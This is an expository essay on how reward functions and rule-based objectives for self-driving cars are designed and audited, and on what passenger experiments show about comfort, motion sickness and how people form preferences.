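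People care about both fuel and collisions, so a car that weighs one against the other correctly leaves them better off. Knox and colleagues distinguish this kind of trade from giving up some safety to stay in the middle of the lane, which makes people worse off.

Researchers know how to shape rewards without changing which behaviour is best. For example, a car might earn a point for every metre it gets closer to its destination and lose a point for every metre it moves away. Driving in circles then earns nothing, but it would earn points if the car never lost any. Eight of the ten projects that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping, but none of the eight papers separated it from the reward for results or discussed whether it was safe. Only two acknowledged using it. One was the racing paper, which reported that its cars missed the best line partly because the reward kept them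 in the centre of the track.

### A crash compared with a parked car

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that never leaves its parking space with one that drives well until it crashes halfway through the trip. They assumed that everyone concerned would prefer the parked car.

The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and small amounts for gaining speed. It subtracts up to 2 points for leaving the lane and 0.00002 points for a collision that does the maximum damage, the same amount it gives for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km trip, a successful drive scores about 1,003, a drive that crashes halfway scores about 501, and a parked car scores 0.

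A car trained on the function still has good reason to avoid a crash if it can finish the trip, because finishing scores twice as much as crashing halfway. The problem arises when the car can't be confident of finishing, for instance in a snowstorm, and ought to stay where it is.

The problem also arises when something blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but the penalty for lost time can eventually exceed the penalty for a crash. Another of the functions subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane. A car that waits behind an obstacle until its 50-second time limit runs out loses 50 points, while one that drives into the obstacle at once loses about 11. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn of the same problem with rewards for progress.

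### How many kilometres per crash

The third check asks how reliable a car must be before the reward function favours driving over staying parked. Let p be the share of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. At the indifference point, the average score of driving equals the score of staying parked:

parked score = p × success score + (1 − p) × crash score

Suppose a trip is 10 km long, and the function gives +100 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash halfway. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1/3. At that rate, the car crashes on two trips for every one it completes. Those three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 km, so a car that crashes every 10 km on average scores the same as a parked one.

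More generally, when staying parked scores 0, the distance per crash at the indifference point is (crash penalty ÷ success reward + ½) × trip length.

| Crash penalty | Kilometres per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 105 |
| 20,000 | 2,005 |
| 10 million | about 1 million |

If arriving earns a reward of 100, a designer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per crash therefore needs a crash penalty of about 10 million. Few people would make the penalty 100,000 times the reward by picking numbers that look reasonable.

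Knox and colleagues scored nine functions, and only two ranked a crash below staying parked, so only those two had an indifference point. It was 0.11 km per crash for the function for crossing intersections and 1.02 km per crash for the one for driving through crowds. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16–17-year-old drivers in the United States crash about 2,000 times less often than once every 1.02 km, the stricter of the two indifference points.

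The result for the crowd-driving function depends on how the parked car is scored. The function subtracts 1 point per second, and Knox and colleagues applied that penalty to the parked car for 120 seconds, for a score of −120. A successful drive scores about −31. But if staying parked meant not sending the car out at all, it would score 0 and beat even a perfect drive. The function would then be too strict for the car to drive at all, which is also a fault, but not a reckless one. The same change moves the intersection function only from 0.11 to 0.26 km per crash, and the other seven functions still score a crash above staying parked.

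A practical argument for small crash penalties is that a car just starting to learn crashes constantly, so a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) combines a large crash penalty with continuous shaping rewards, but reports that the car learned to drive safely even when the penalty was zero and it earned nothing after a collision. This suggests that the penalty may not be what teaches a car to avoid crashes. However, a reward without a crash penalty still gives the car no reason to stay parked when the risk is high.

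Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every attribute in money, which would remove the need for arbitrary weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $5 more than it costs, driving is worthwhile as long as the car kills no more than one person every 23 million km. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours, or about 48 million km at the speed they assume. A car about twice as deadly as human drivers would therefore be acceptable under the money-based objective, which compares driving only with staying at home. The $5 is an assumption, and a lower value would make the objective stricter.

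### Why leaving out comfort rewards harsh driving

Suppose a car pulls away from a traffic light, speeds up to 10 metres per second and then holds that speed. If it accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers the first 25 metres in 5 seconds. At 5 metres per second squared, it covers the same distance in 3.5 seconds. A reward that counts progress but not the passengers' experience scores the harsher acceleration higher because it saves 1.5 seconds, and the same problem arises with hard braking. Knox and colleagues use the passengers' experience as their example of a missing attribute.

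A badly chosen measure of comfort can encourage harsher driving. The smoothness term in the crowd-driving function subtracts 0.1 points for every tenth of a second in which the car accelerates or brakes, however hard. The gentle start would lose 5 points under this term and the harsh one only 2, so a car free to choose its acceleration would have a second incentive to start harshly.

Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers that left out comfort, including the CARLA paper. Others penalised acceleration, jerk or sharp steering, but none covered every aspect of comfort that the team considered relevant. Two penalised hard braking, which can conflict with safety. The industry standard measures vibration reaching the passengers' spines, which is of little use for judging how comfortably a car corners. At least seven of the reviewed papers were also in Knox and colleagues' sample, so the two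 audits are not independent.

When designers do include comfort, giving it more weight makes the ride smoother. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), a simulated car received a user's preferences as weights. Its average jerk fell with more weight on comfort and rose with more weight on aggressiveness.

Jerk doesn't cover everything passengers care about, though. Knox and colleagues describe the fear passengers feel when a driver brakes later than they would have, leaving them unsure whether the driver has seen the car ahead. They can feel this even when the stop is safe. Passengers could rate each ride, but surveys can be biased, and one after every trip would annoy people. Knox and colleagues suggest also looking at whether passengers use the service again, though that depends on price, waiting time and other factors as well as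 comfort.

Progress is also hard to measure. If a car earns points in proportion to the distance it covers, a service that always drops people off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second for their own commutes.

### Adjusting the reward until the car drives well

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards started with a weighted sum, trained a car, watched it drive, and changed the weights or attributes until they were satisfied. This is probably why the audit found no spectacular loopholes, since the designers would have noticed a car driving in circles and fixed the reward.

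A reward that designers tune by trial and error may work only with the learning algorithm, training time and roads they used to tune it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computational experiments that a reward function can fit one learning algorithm and its settings too closely. They then observed experts designing rewards and found similar signs of overfitting.

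The experts also tended to judge each step separately, comparing one action with another, but a learning algorithm adds up the rewards over the whole drive. One urban-driving reward function in the earlier audit gives up to 1 point for every tenth of a second at the right speed and subtracts 1 point if the drive ends in a crash. For a single step, the crash looks like the worst possible result. Over a two-minute drive, however, the car can collect 1,200 points, and a crash subtracts only 1 of them.

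Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping reward, and when watching the car changes the designers' understanding of what they want. An engineer who feels sick while riding in the car and adds a comfort term has discovered a missing attribute, but one who raises the progress reward because the car learned too slowly has changed the task to suit the algorithm. Both changes produce a new set of weights, so designers need to record the reason for each change to be able to tell them apart later.

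### What has changed since, and what companies keep back

More recent work points to the same practices, though it doesn't show how common they are. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for reaching waypoints and pointing the right way, and penalties for driving differently from an expert. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) scores possible actions against traffic rules but also penalises actions that differ from an expert's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) still describes trial and error as the usual way to fix a reward, and proposes learning the repairs from people's preferences instead.

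Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed added the reward terms together, often without weights. None adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the region or the weather, and the reviewed functions consistently overlooked economic factors such as fuel. The only method they found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' list of checks, which people must carry out by hand. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since proposed a score for how well a reward function preserves people's preferences between drives. The score could extend the comparison between a crash and a parked car to many other pairs, but it would cover only differences that the people ranking them notice.

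The audits cover research papers, and outsiders can't run the same checks on a commercial car unless its maker publishes the objective. One company has published a partial account. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described how their employer, nuTonomy, specified the behavior of its self-driving cars. They reported that the production software had about 15 rules, but the rules in the paper are simplified examples, and they state in a footnote that these are not the precise specification the company used. Readers therefore can't tell which attributes the cars took into account, how the cars measured them or which took priority. The account is also several years old.

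### Ranked rules instead of weights

In nuTonomy's method, each rule measures how badly a drive violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. The measure for a speed limit could be the number of seconds spent above it. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One drive is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a more important one. The designers can leave the priority between two rules open. Some drives then can't be ranked against each other, and the planner may choose either.

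Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose lane is blocked. Suppose the obstacle is a stopped lorry and the lane has a solid line on the side of oncoming traffic. The car has four options:

| Option | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the lorry | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes | Longer |
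| Cross the line | No | Yes | No | Longer still |
| Cross the line with a wide detour | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Getting past the lorry ranks first, keeping to the lane and keeping clear of the lorry come next, and a short path ranks last. Waiting is therefore the worst option. The car crosses the line by the shorter route if keeping clear ranks above keeping to the lane, but stays in its lane and passes close to the lorry if the order is reversed. Censi and colleagues ran both orders on the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe, and it chose these two paths.

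A rule against collisions ranks above all the others. If a car is coming the other way and crossing would cause a crash, the options that involve crossing rank last, however long the lorry has been there. No amount of time saved can make up for a collision, so the designers don't need to find the penalty of 10 million from the earlier example. The car also needs no special exception to break the lane rule to avoid hitting something.

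However, a strict ranking can't let a large gain on one objective outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. Suppose the lorry fills the lane, so the car can only wait or cross the line. If getting past ranks higher than not crossing the line, the car crosses at once, even if the lorry is about to drive off, and if it ranks lower, the car waits for as long as the lorry is there. With weights, the designers could subtract 1 point per second of waiting and 30 for crossing, and the car would cross when it expected to wait longer than 30 seconds.

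The trips across town have the same problem. If the objective ranks time first, the car takes A, which has 12 hard brakings. If it ranks braking first, the car takes B, which has none, and would do so even if B took an hour. Neither ranking selects C, a compromise with 3 hard brakings that many passengers might want.

Designers can get C by changing what the rule measures. If it counts only hard brakings beyond the third, B and C both comply fully and the car picks C because it is faster. A rule about blocked lanes could also count only the time after the first 30 seconds. Somebody has to choose these thresholds, just as with weights, but they are easier to discuss because a regulator or passenger can have an opinion on whether 30 seconds is long enough to wait behind a lorry.

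Weights also enter ranked objectives in other ways. Rulebooks allow designers to combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues do this for a lane change near an intersection, where the chosen constant determines the path. Training also tends to require a single number. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) arranges its attributes in levels inspired by rulebooks, then adds them up with a weight for each level. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) instead keeps the order of priority during training, and criticises methods that merge separate attributes into one value.

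### What still has to be on the list

A ranking covers only the rules that somebody has written. Having no rule about braking has the same effect as giving braking a weight of zero. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Their cars had about 15, though they drove only in a limited area.

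When people notice a missing preference, the designers have to decide where to rank the new rule. Censi and colleagues prove that adding it at the bottom never reverses an existing preference between two drives, which makes this a safe way to update a deployed car. But a rule at the bottom matters only when the others don't settle the choice. If path length ranks just above comfort and the car measures it to the centimetre, two paths will almost never tie on length, so the comfort rule will almost never affect the choice. Comfort may need a higher rank to have an effect, and the designers then have to check every decision that the change could reverse.

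*ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, uses people's judgements to adjust the priority order of groups of driving rules. In each round, its algorithm tests every swap of two groups and keeps the one that most improves agreement with the judgements. It stops when no swap improves agreement. With 12 groups, about as many as Censi and colleagues expected to need, each round tests 66 swaps, compared with about 479 million possible orders. The algorithm can correct a bad ranking, but it can't add a missing rule.

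Some decisions about how to rank rules are also moral ones. In another test, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles appear suddenly about 12 metres in front of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook gave higher priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the planner stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with a vehicle driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices alone, and that regulation should set priorities for safety and liability after a public debate.

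### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a more precise set of safety rules. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty to take reasonable care. It has five rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way when necessary, even if you have priority.
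- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes rules that could support a mathematical proof of safety, because testing takes too long. To show that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles, and would have to start over whenever it changed the planning software.

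For the first rule, the model calculates a safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

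Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 40 metres. If B is 6, the distance falls to 32 metres, but the rear car may crash if the front car brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would be 65 metres, which would make normal traffic difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values.

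The choice also affects comfort. If the rear car were set to brake at only 2 metres per second squared, a gentle stop, it would need a gap of about 96 metres. Passengers would have a smoother ride, but the road would carry fewer cars and other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The formula shows this trade-off but not which side of it people prefer.

A similar formula applies when the car crosses the solid line to pass the lorry. Suppose it travels at 8 metres per second and an oncoming car at 14. If the passing car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and the oncoming car at 3, with the same response time and acceleration as before, the safe distance is about 59 metres. Once they are closer than that, both cars have to brake.

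The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model implies that there will be no accidents if every road user keeps to its rules and the assumptions behind them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to confirm this for collisions along the direction of travel, but its proof doesn't cover sideways movement. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. People therefore still have to decide where that line should be, since a proof can only show that a car doesn't cross it.

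RSS also limits what a car may do without giving it a complete objective. None of its five rules requires a car to make progress, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to avoid rules so cautious that cars would block traffic. A car that has stopped in the street because of a plastic bag, with drivers queued behind it, complies with all five.

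## What experiments with passengers show about comfort and unstated preferences

None of the five RSS rules mentions the people inside the car. An engineer who wants to add a comfort term needs to know which motions passengers dislike, how strongly they dislike them and how much they agree. Asking passengers helps only if they already know what they want, and several experiments suggest that people often work this out while judging the result.

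### Jolts

*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of motion that make a ride unpleasant. Slow, repeated changes of speed or direction make people sick if they go on long enough. Fast vibration causes discomfort and, with long exposure, may contribute to back pain. Single events such as braking or changing lanes feel uncomfortable immediately.

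The researchers measured the third kind with 23 university staff and students, who sat in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. They kept their eyes closed while the platform gave them 136 pushes in random order, forwards, backwards, left or right. Each push lasted from about 0.1 to 2.5 seconds. After each one, participants rated their discomfort with a number, where 100 stood for the discomfort of an average push they had felt in training. At the end they said which numbers they would call "excellent", "so-so", "terrible" and so on, which let the researchers put everyone's answers on one scale.

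The strength of the acceleration affected comfort most, and 22 of the 23 participants found stronger acceleration more uncomfortable. The table gives the highest peak acceleration, in metres per second squared, that a typical participant would still put in each category.

| Rating | Forwards | Backwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
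| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

By this table, braking at 2 metres per second squared would feel very bad, because braking accelerates the body backwards. Yet about 1% of the accelerations the team recorded during ordinary urban driving in The Hague were stronger than 2.2 metres per second squared.

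The table probably overstates how uncomfortable a real ride would be. A beep came before each push, but participants couldn't tell how strong the push would be or which way it would go, and they said afterwards that the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency*, Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge (2026) tested braking with 41 people in a real automated car on a test track. The car braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres per second squared for crosswalks and blind intersections. Passengers generally preferred the two lower rates, even though the simulator results would class 2.5 as terrible. They also accepted 3.5 when a pedestrian came into view more unexpectedly.

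So the same deceleration can be acceptable or unpleasant depending on whether the passenger can see a reason for it, and a comfort term based only on the car's accelerometer can't tell the two cases apart. But a visible reason doesn't make all braking comfortable. At the blind intersections, the braking rate affected comfort ratings more than whether another vehicle was approaching.

Comfort terms in reward functions often penalise jerk, but in the simulator, pushes with higher jerk were slightly less uncomfortable on average, probably because they were shorter. A smooth push with peak acceleration A and peak jerk J lasts 2πA/J seconds. At a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s², it lasts 1.7 seconds if the peak jerk is 4 m/s³, but only 0.9 seconds if it is 8 m/s³. Some participants said that the briefest pushes ended too soon to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and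 colleagues did not test the sudden onset of emergency braking, and they do not rule out that very high jerk makes a ride worse.

More jerk reduced discomfort for 12 participants, increased it for 6 and had no clear effect on the other 5. Height, weight, age and sex did not explain the differences, so a company couldn't use them to predict a rider's preference. In the model fitted to everyone's answers, each extra unit of jerk lowers discomfort by about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, while each extra unit of acceleration raises it by about 2.3. If an engineer used those averages to design a car, it would do almost nothing to limit jerk for the six people who found it uncomfortable.

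Using the existing international standard, ISO 2631, would not have solved the problem. Its vibration formula predicts that discomfort grows with the frequency of the motion over the range tested, but participants reported the opposite. The formula explained 24% of the variation in a typical participant's ratings. A model that used peak acceleration, jerk, direction and the shape of the push explained 75%, but it applies only to pushes shaped like those in the experiment.

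### Why a gentle stop has to begin early

At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres each second. If it brakes at a constant rate b, it needs 13.9/b seconds and 13.9²/(2b) metres to stop.

| Braking (m/s²) | Time to stop (seconds) | Distance (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.3 | 64 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 48 |
| 2.5 | 5.6 | 39 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 28 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 16 |

The last row shows a realistic hard stop. *Autonomes Fahren*, a collection on automated driving, assumes a deceleration of about 5 metres per second squared for an average driver with good tyres on a dry road, and 7 for a hypothetical automated car.

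From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead of 6 has to start braking 32 metres, or 2.3 seconds, sooner. It therefore has to start slowing down before it can see whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out, turn round or keep looking at a phone.

Suppose one pedestrian in ten steps into the road. For every ten pedestrians, a car that brakes early for all of them gives its passengers ten gentle slowdowns, nine of them unnecessary, while a car that waits until someone is clearly stepping out gives them one hard stop. If discomfort simply adds up, braking early is more comfortable only when a hard stop is more than ten times as bad as a gentle slowdown. If only one pedestrian in a hundred steps out, the hard stop has to be more than a hundred times as bad.

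Giving comfort more weight can therefore make a car less cautious, because an easy way to avoid unnecessary braking is to wait for more evidence of a hazard. Waiting leaves less distance to stop if the road is wet or the car detects the hazard late. Uber had programmed its test cars to hold off braking when a hazard might be a false alarm, before one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Passengers also react to how safe a manoeuvre looks, which acceleration alone doesn't capture. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) describes an experiment in which 32 people experienced a calm and a more aggressive driving style, with and without a pedestrian. Everyone could tell the styles apart when the pedestrian was there, but seven people got them wrong when the road was clear. A comfort test on an empty road could therefore miss much of what passengers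 notice about a driving style. Software that read emotions from faces did not detect when passengers felt unsafe, so it would have been a poor substitute for asking them. One participant objected that hearing about the aggressive style beforehand had served as a warning, which may have weakened the reaction the researchers wanted to measure.

Repeated false alarms can also eventually make some passengers motion sick. If the car brakes for two seconds, takes four to get back up to speed and repeats this along a street full of crossings, passengers go through one cycle every six seconds, which is slow enough to cause motion sickness.

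### Motion sickness

The usual explanation of motion sickness is that the eyes, the balance organs in the inner ear and the rest of the body give the brain conflicting information about movement. According to *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles*, horizontal motion causes more sickness in cars than vertical motion, and people are most sensitive to it below 0.2 cycles per second, or one cycle every five seconds. The motion sickness section of ISO 2631, however, mainly covers vertical motion.

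Engineers often estimate the risk of sickness with the motion sickness dose value. They filter the acceleration to emphasise the frequencies that make people sick, square it, add it up over the trip and take the square root. Doubling the duration of the same motion therefore gives about 1.4 times the dose. A reward function that scores each tenth of a second separately can't detect a six-second cycle, so a car using it could avoid every jolt and still make passengers sick.

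Drivers rarely get sick because they control the car and know what it will do next. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* describes passengers as much more vulnerable, especially when they take their eyes off the road. Being able to read or work during the trip is one of the main attractions of a self-driving car, but doing so makes sickness more likely.

Estimates of how many people will get motion sick in automated cars vary widely. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* cites a survey of 4,479 people in Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 46% had been motion sick in the previous five years. The figure for China was 61.7%. One forecast is that about two-thirds of passengers in automated cars will experience motion sickness, and another is that 6–10% of American adults will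 feel it often, usually or always. The two forecasts may be compatible, because many people who feel sick once may not feel sick regularly. But a company estimating how many riders it would lose would reach very different numbers depending on which forecast it used.

In *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured passengers' motion sickness on public roads in South Korea. Professional drivers took 24 women on up to 13 half-hour drives each, on different days, round a seven-kilometre loop. Each drive followed a set pattern, with accelerations that peaked at 2 to 3 metres per second squared or braking that peaked at 1 to 2. The women sat in the back and watched videos behind curtains that hid the road. Every two minutes, they rated their sickness from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting). In the acceleration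 drives, some women's ratings reached 6, the point where nausea begins, even though the peaks were far below those of an emergency stop.

The researchers had selected people who were likely to get sick. From 617 women who had filled in a questionnaire about past motion sickness, they invited only those with at least roughly average scores. They left out men because women tend to report more symptoms. *A Wearable Brain–Computer Interface for Mitigating Car Sickness via Attention Shifting* also selected for susceptibility, and excluded 122 of the 228 people who signed up for its experiments because they never or rarely got car sick, although the advertisements had asked for people who did.

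An engineer who uses one comfort weight for everyone has to choose between these groups. A car smooth enough for the women in the Korean study would probably seem slow to most of the 122, and a car tuned to the average rider would still make the most susceptible riders ill. Letting riders choose a smoother setting would help, but only if those who need it know that before the trip.

Some remedies for motion sickness don't change how the car drives. A sound, a light or a vibration in the seat can warn passengers of the next manoeuvre, and repeated exposure may build up tolerance. If surprise causes much of the sickness, a warning could reduce it without lengthening the trip. Designers can easily overlook this option if they can express comfort only as a penalty on the car's motion.

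### Drivers who don't recognise their own driving

One way to avoid choosing comfort weights by hand is to copy how each owner drives. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether owners would like this. Fifteen students drove a course in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulator performed some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that the students would not recognise the recording.

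On average, the students preferred a driving style more defensive than their own, with features such as longer gaps and slower turns. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of the four test tasks. The preference depended on the situation, and the difference was clear in only two of the tasks. In one of the other two, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car but still liked that car best.

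On each task, between 80% and 93% of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to how they drove, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style was theirs. Guessing among the four styles would be wrong 75% of the time, so they did better than chance, but not by much. One student, watching a replay of their own lane change, said the car had left more room than "I would have probably".

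A car that learned from these students' driving would have learned a style they didn't want as passengers, usually one that was too aggressive. Asking them to describe their driving might have worked better, since the way they thought they drove was close to what they liked. But this similarity may arise partly because people who enjoy a ride assume they would have driven the same way.

The experiment is better evidence for the direction of the preference than for its size. The simulator did not move, so students judged the aggressive style without feeling its motion. They could only pick the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The statistical test also treated each person's choices on different tasks as independent data points, which overstates the evidence from 15 people.

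### Criteria that form during grading

People who judge the output of a new kind of machine may have much less relevant experience than the students in the simulator, who had been driving for years. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine software practitioners who were writing automatic checks for a language model, a program that generates text. The model had to pick out the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets. A tool suggested criteria for a good answer, and the participants could edit the list, mark answers as good or bad, and see how well the automatic checks agreed with their marks.

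The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and saw two forms of it, each in five of the nine participants. In the first, people wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad answer they had not imagined. Designers can leave an attribute out of a car's objective in the same way.

In the second form, people changed what an existing criterion meant. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Another participant was unsure whether the model should keep a company's name when it appeared as a hashtag, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

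The participants may have changed "all" to "most" because they realised that the strict rule had never reflected what they wanted, or because they had lowered their standards to match what the model could do. The same uncertainty applies to a passenger who stops complaining about hard braking after a month. A company that retunes its objective to current ratings would mistake lowered standards for approval.

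Earlier grades can also distort later ones. One participant twice marked an answer as bad to be consistent with previous marks, without believing it was bad. A system that learns from ratings would count both marks as preferences. Another participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Similarly, it seems sensible to ask car riders for their preferences after several trips rather than when they install the app.

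An experiment in which nine people graded lists of names is weak evidence about driving, but psychologists had found much the same thing decades earlier in larger experiments with real money. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic reviews studies in which people's preferences changed with the method used to ask about them. He concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering, particularly when the decision is complex or unfamiliar.

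Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered visitors to a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the second one higher 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second one higher. Slovic thinks this happens mainly because a question about money draws attention to the largest amount on offer.

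Another experiment, closer to the choice between trips across town, compared two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people were asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. People who choose tend to rely on the attribute that seems most important, which gives them an easy reason, while people who fill in a number have to trade one amount against another.

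An engineer can ask passengers how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid hard braking, or watch which of two trips they choose. If passengers think comfort matters more than two minutes, their choices should produce a larger penalty for braking than their answers do. Neither penalty is obviously correct. These experiments did not involve rides, so the gap between the two penalties might be smaller or larger for braking than for road safety.

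Preferences can also become more consistent. Economists who doubted the casino results repeated the experiments with higher stakes and better instructions, and the reversals persisted. Two later studies eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same kind of decision repeatedly, received feedback and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. Regular riders get repetition and feedback on every trip, so their preferences may also become more consistent, though they face no penalty for inconsistency.

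People's dislike of jolts seems fairly stable, not just a product of the questionnaire. In the moving simulator, 22 of 23 people found stronger pushes worse, without having to weigh them against anything. But people may work out how much extra travel time they would accept to avoid a jolt only when asked, and engineers need that number to set the weight on comfort.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book of the same title, *The Construction of Preference*, describes people using whatever cues are available, even misleading ones, and a company's questions are among those cues. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". A car company could do this by letting passengers experience both trips, showing them the difference in minutes and asking in more than one way. If the answers disagree, the company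 at least knows that the weight is uncertain, which a single survey would not have revealed.

### Short rides with nowhere to go

Most of the people in these experiments were young and healthy. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* describes a sample of 60 people aged 21 to 28, all of normal weight and without back pain, neck pain or balance disorders. The researchers had good scientific reasons for that choice, but it leaves out passengers who may suffer most from a jolt. A trained human driver stood in for the automated car because the researchers considered tests with real ones too difficult to run safely. Passengers may trust such a driver more than software.

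Kim and colleagues cite a comparison in which people's motion sickness symptoms in a moving simulator correlated with their symptoms on the road, but stomach symptoms were more prominent on the road and drowsiness was more prominent in the simulator. Simulator tests could therefore rank two driving styles correctly and still underestimate how often passengers will need to stop the car.

Many of the rides were also people's first with the system. A nervous passenger may prefer a cautious car on the first day and find it irritating by the twentieth, or may not notice the braking until the novelty has worn off. Even the 13 drives in the Korean study compared different patterns of motion, so they don't show how someone's taste changes when the car drives the same way every day.

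For anyone setting weights, the biggest limitation of these experiments is that participants had nowhere to be. A slower ride did not make them late for work or raise their fare, so they gave up almost nothing by preferring the gentle stop or the defensive style. The experiments can show that people dislike hard braking, and roughly how much worse one push is than another. To learn how many minutes a commuter would give up to avoid hard braking, researchers need to study people who are trying to get somewhere.

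## What experiments show about machines that learn preferences from people

Engineers who don't know how many seconds a passenger would give up to avoid hard braking can let software estimate that number from people's behaviour, such as how they drive, which of two rides they choose, or when they grab the steering wheel. Most of these methods assume that somebody has already listed every attribute that matters to people, and estimate only the weights. A few also look for attributes missing from the list.

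### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, usually a person's. The algorithm picks initial weights for the reward function, simulates how a machine with those weights would behave, and compares the result with the demonstration. If the person braked hard twice on a trip and the simulated car does so nine times, the algorithm raises the penalty for hard braking and tries again.

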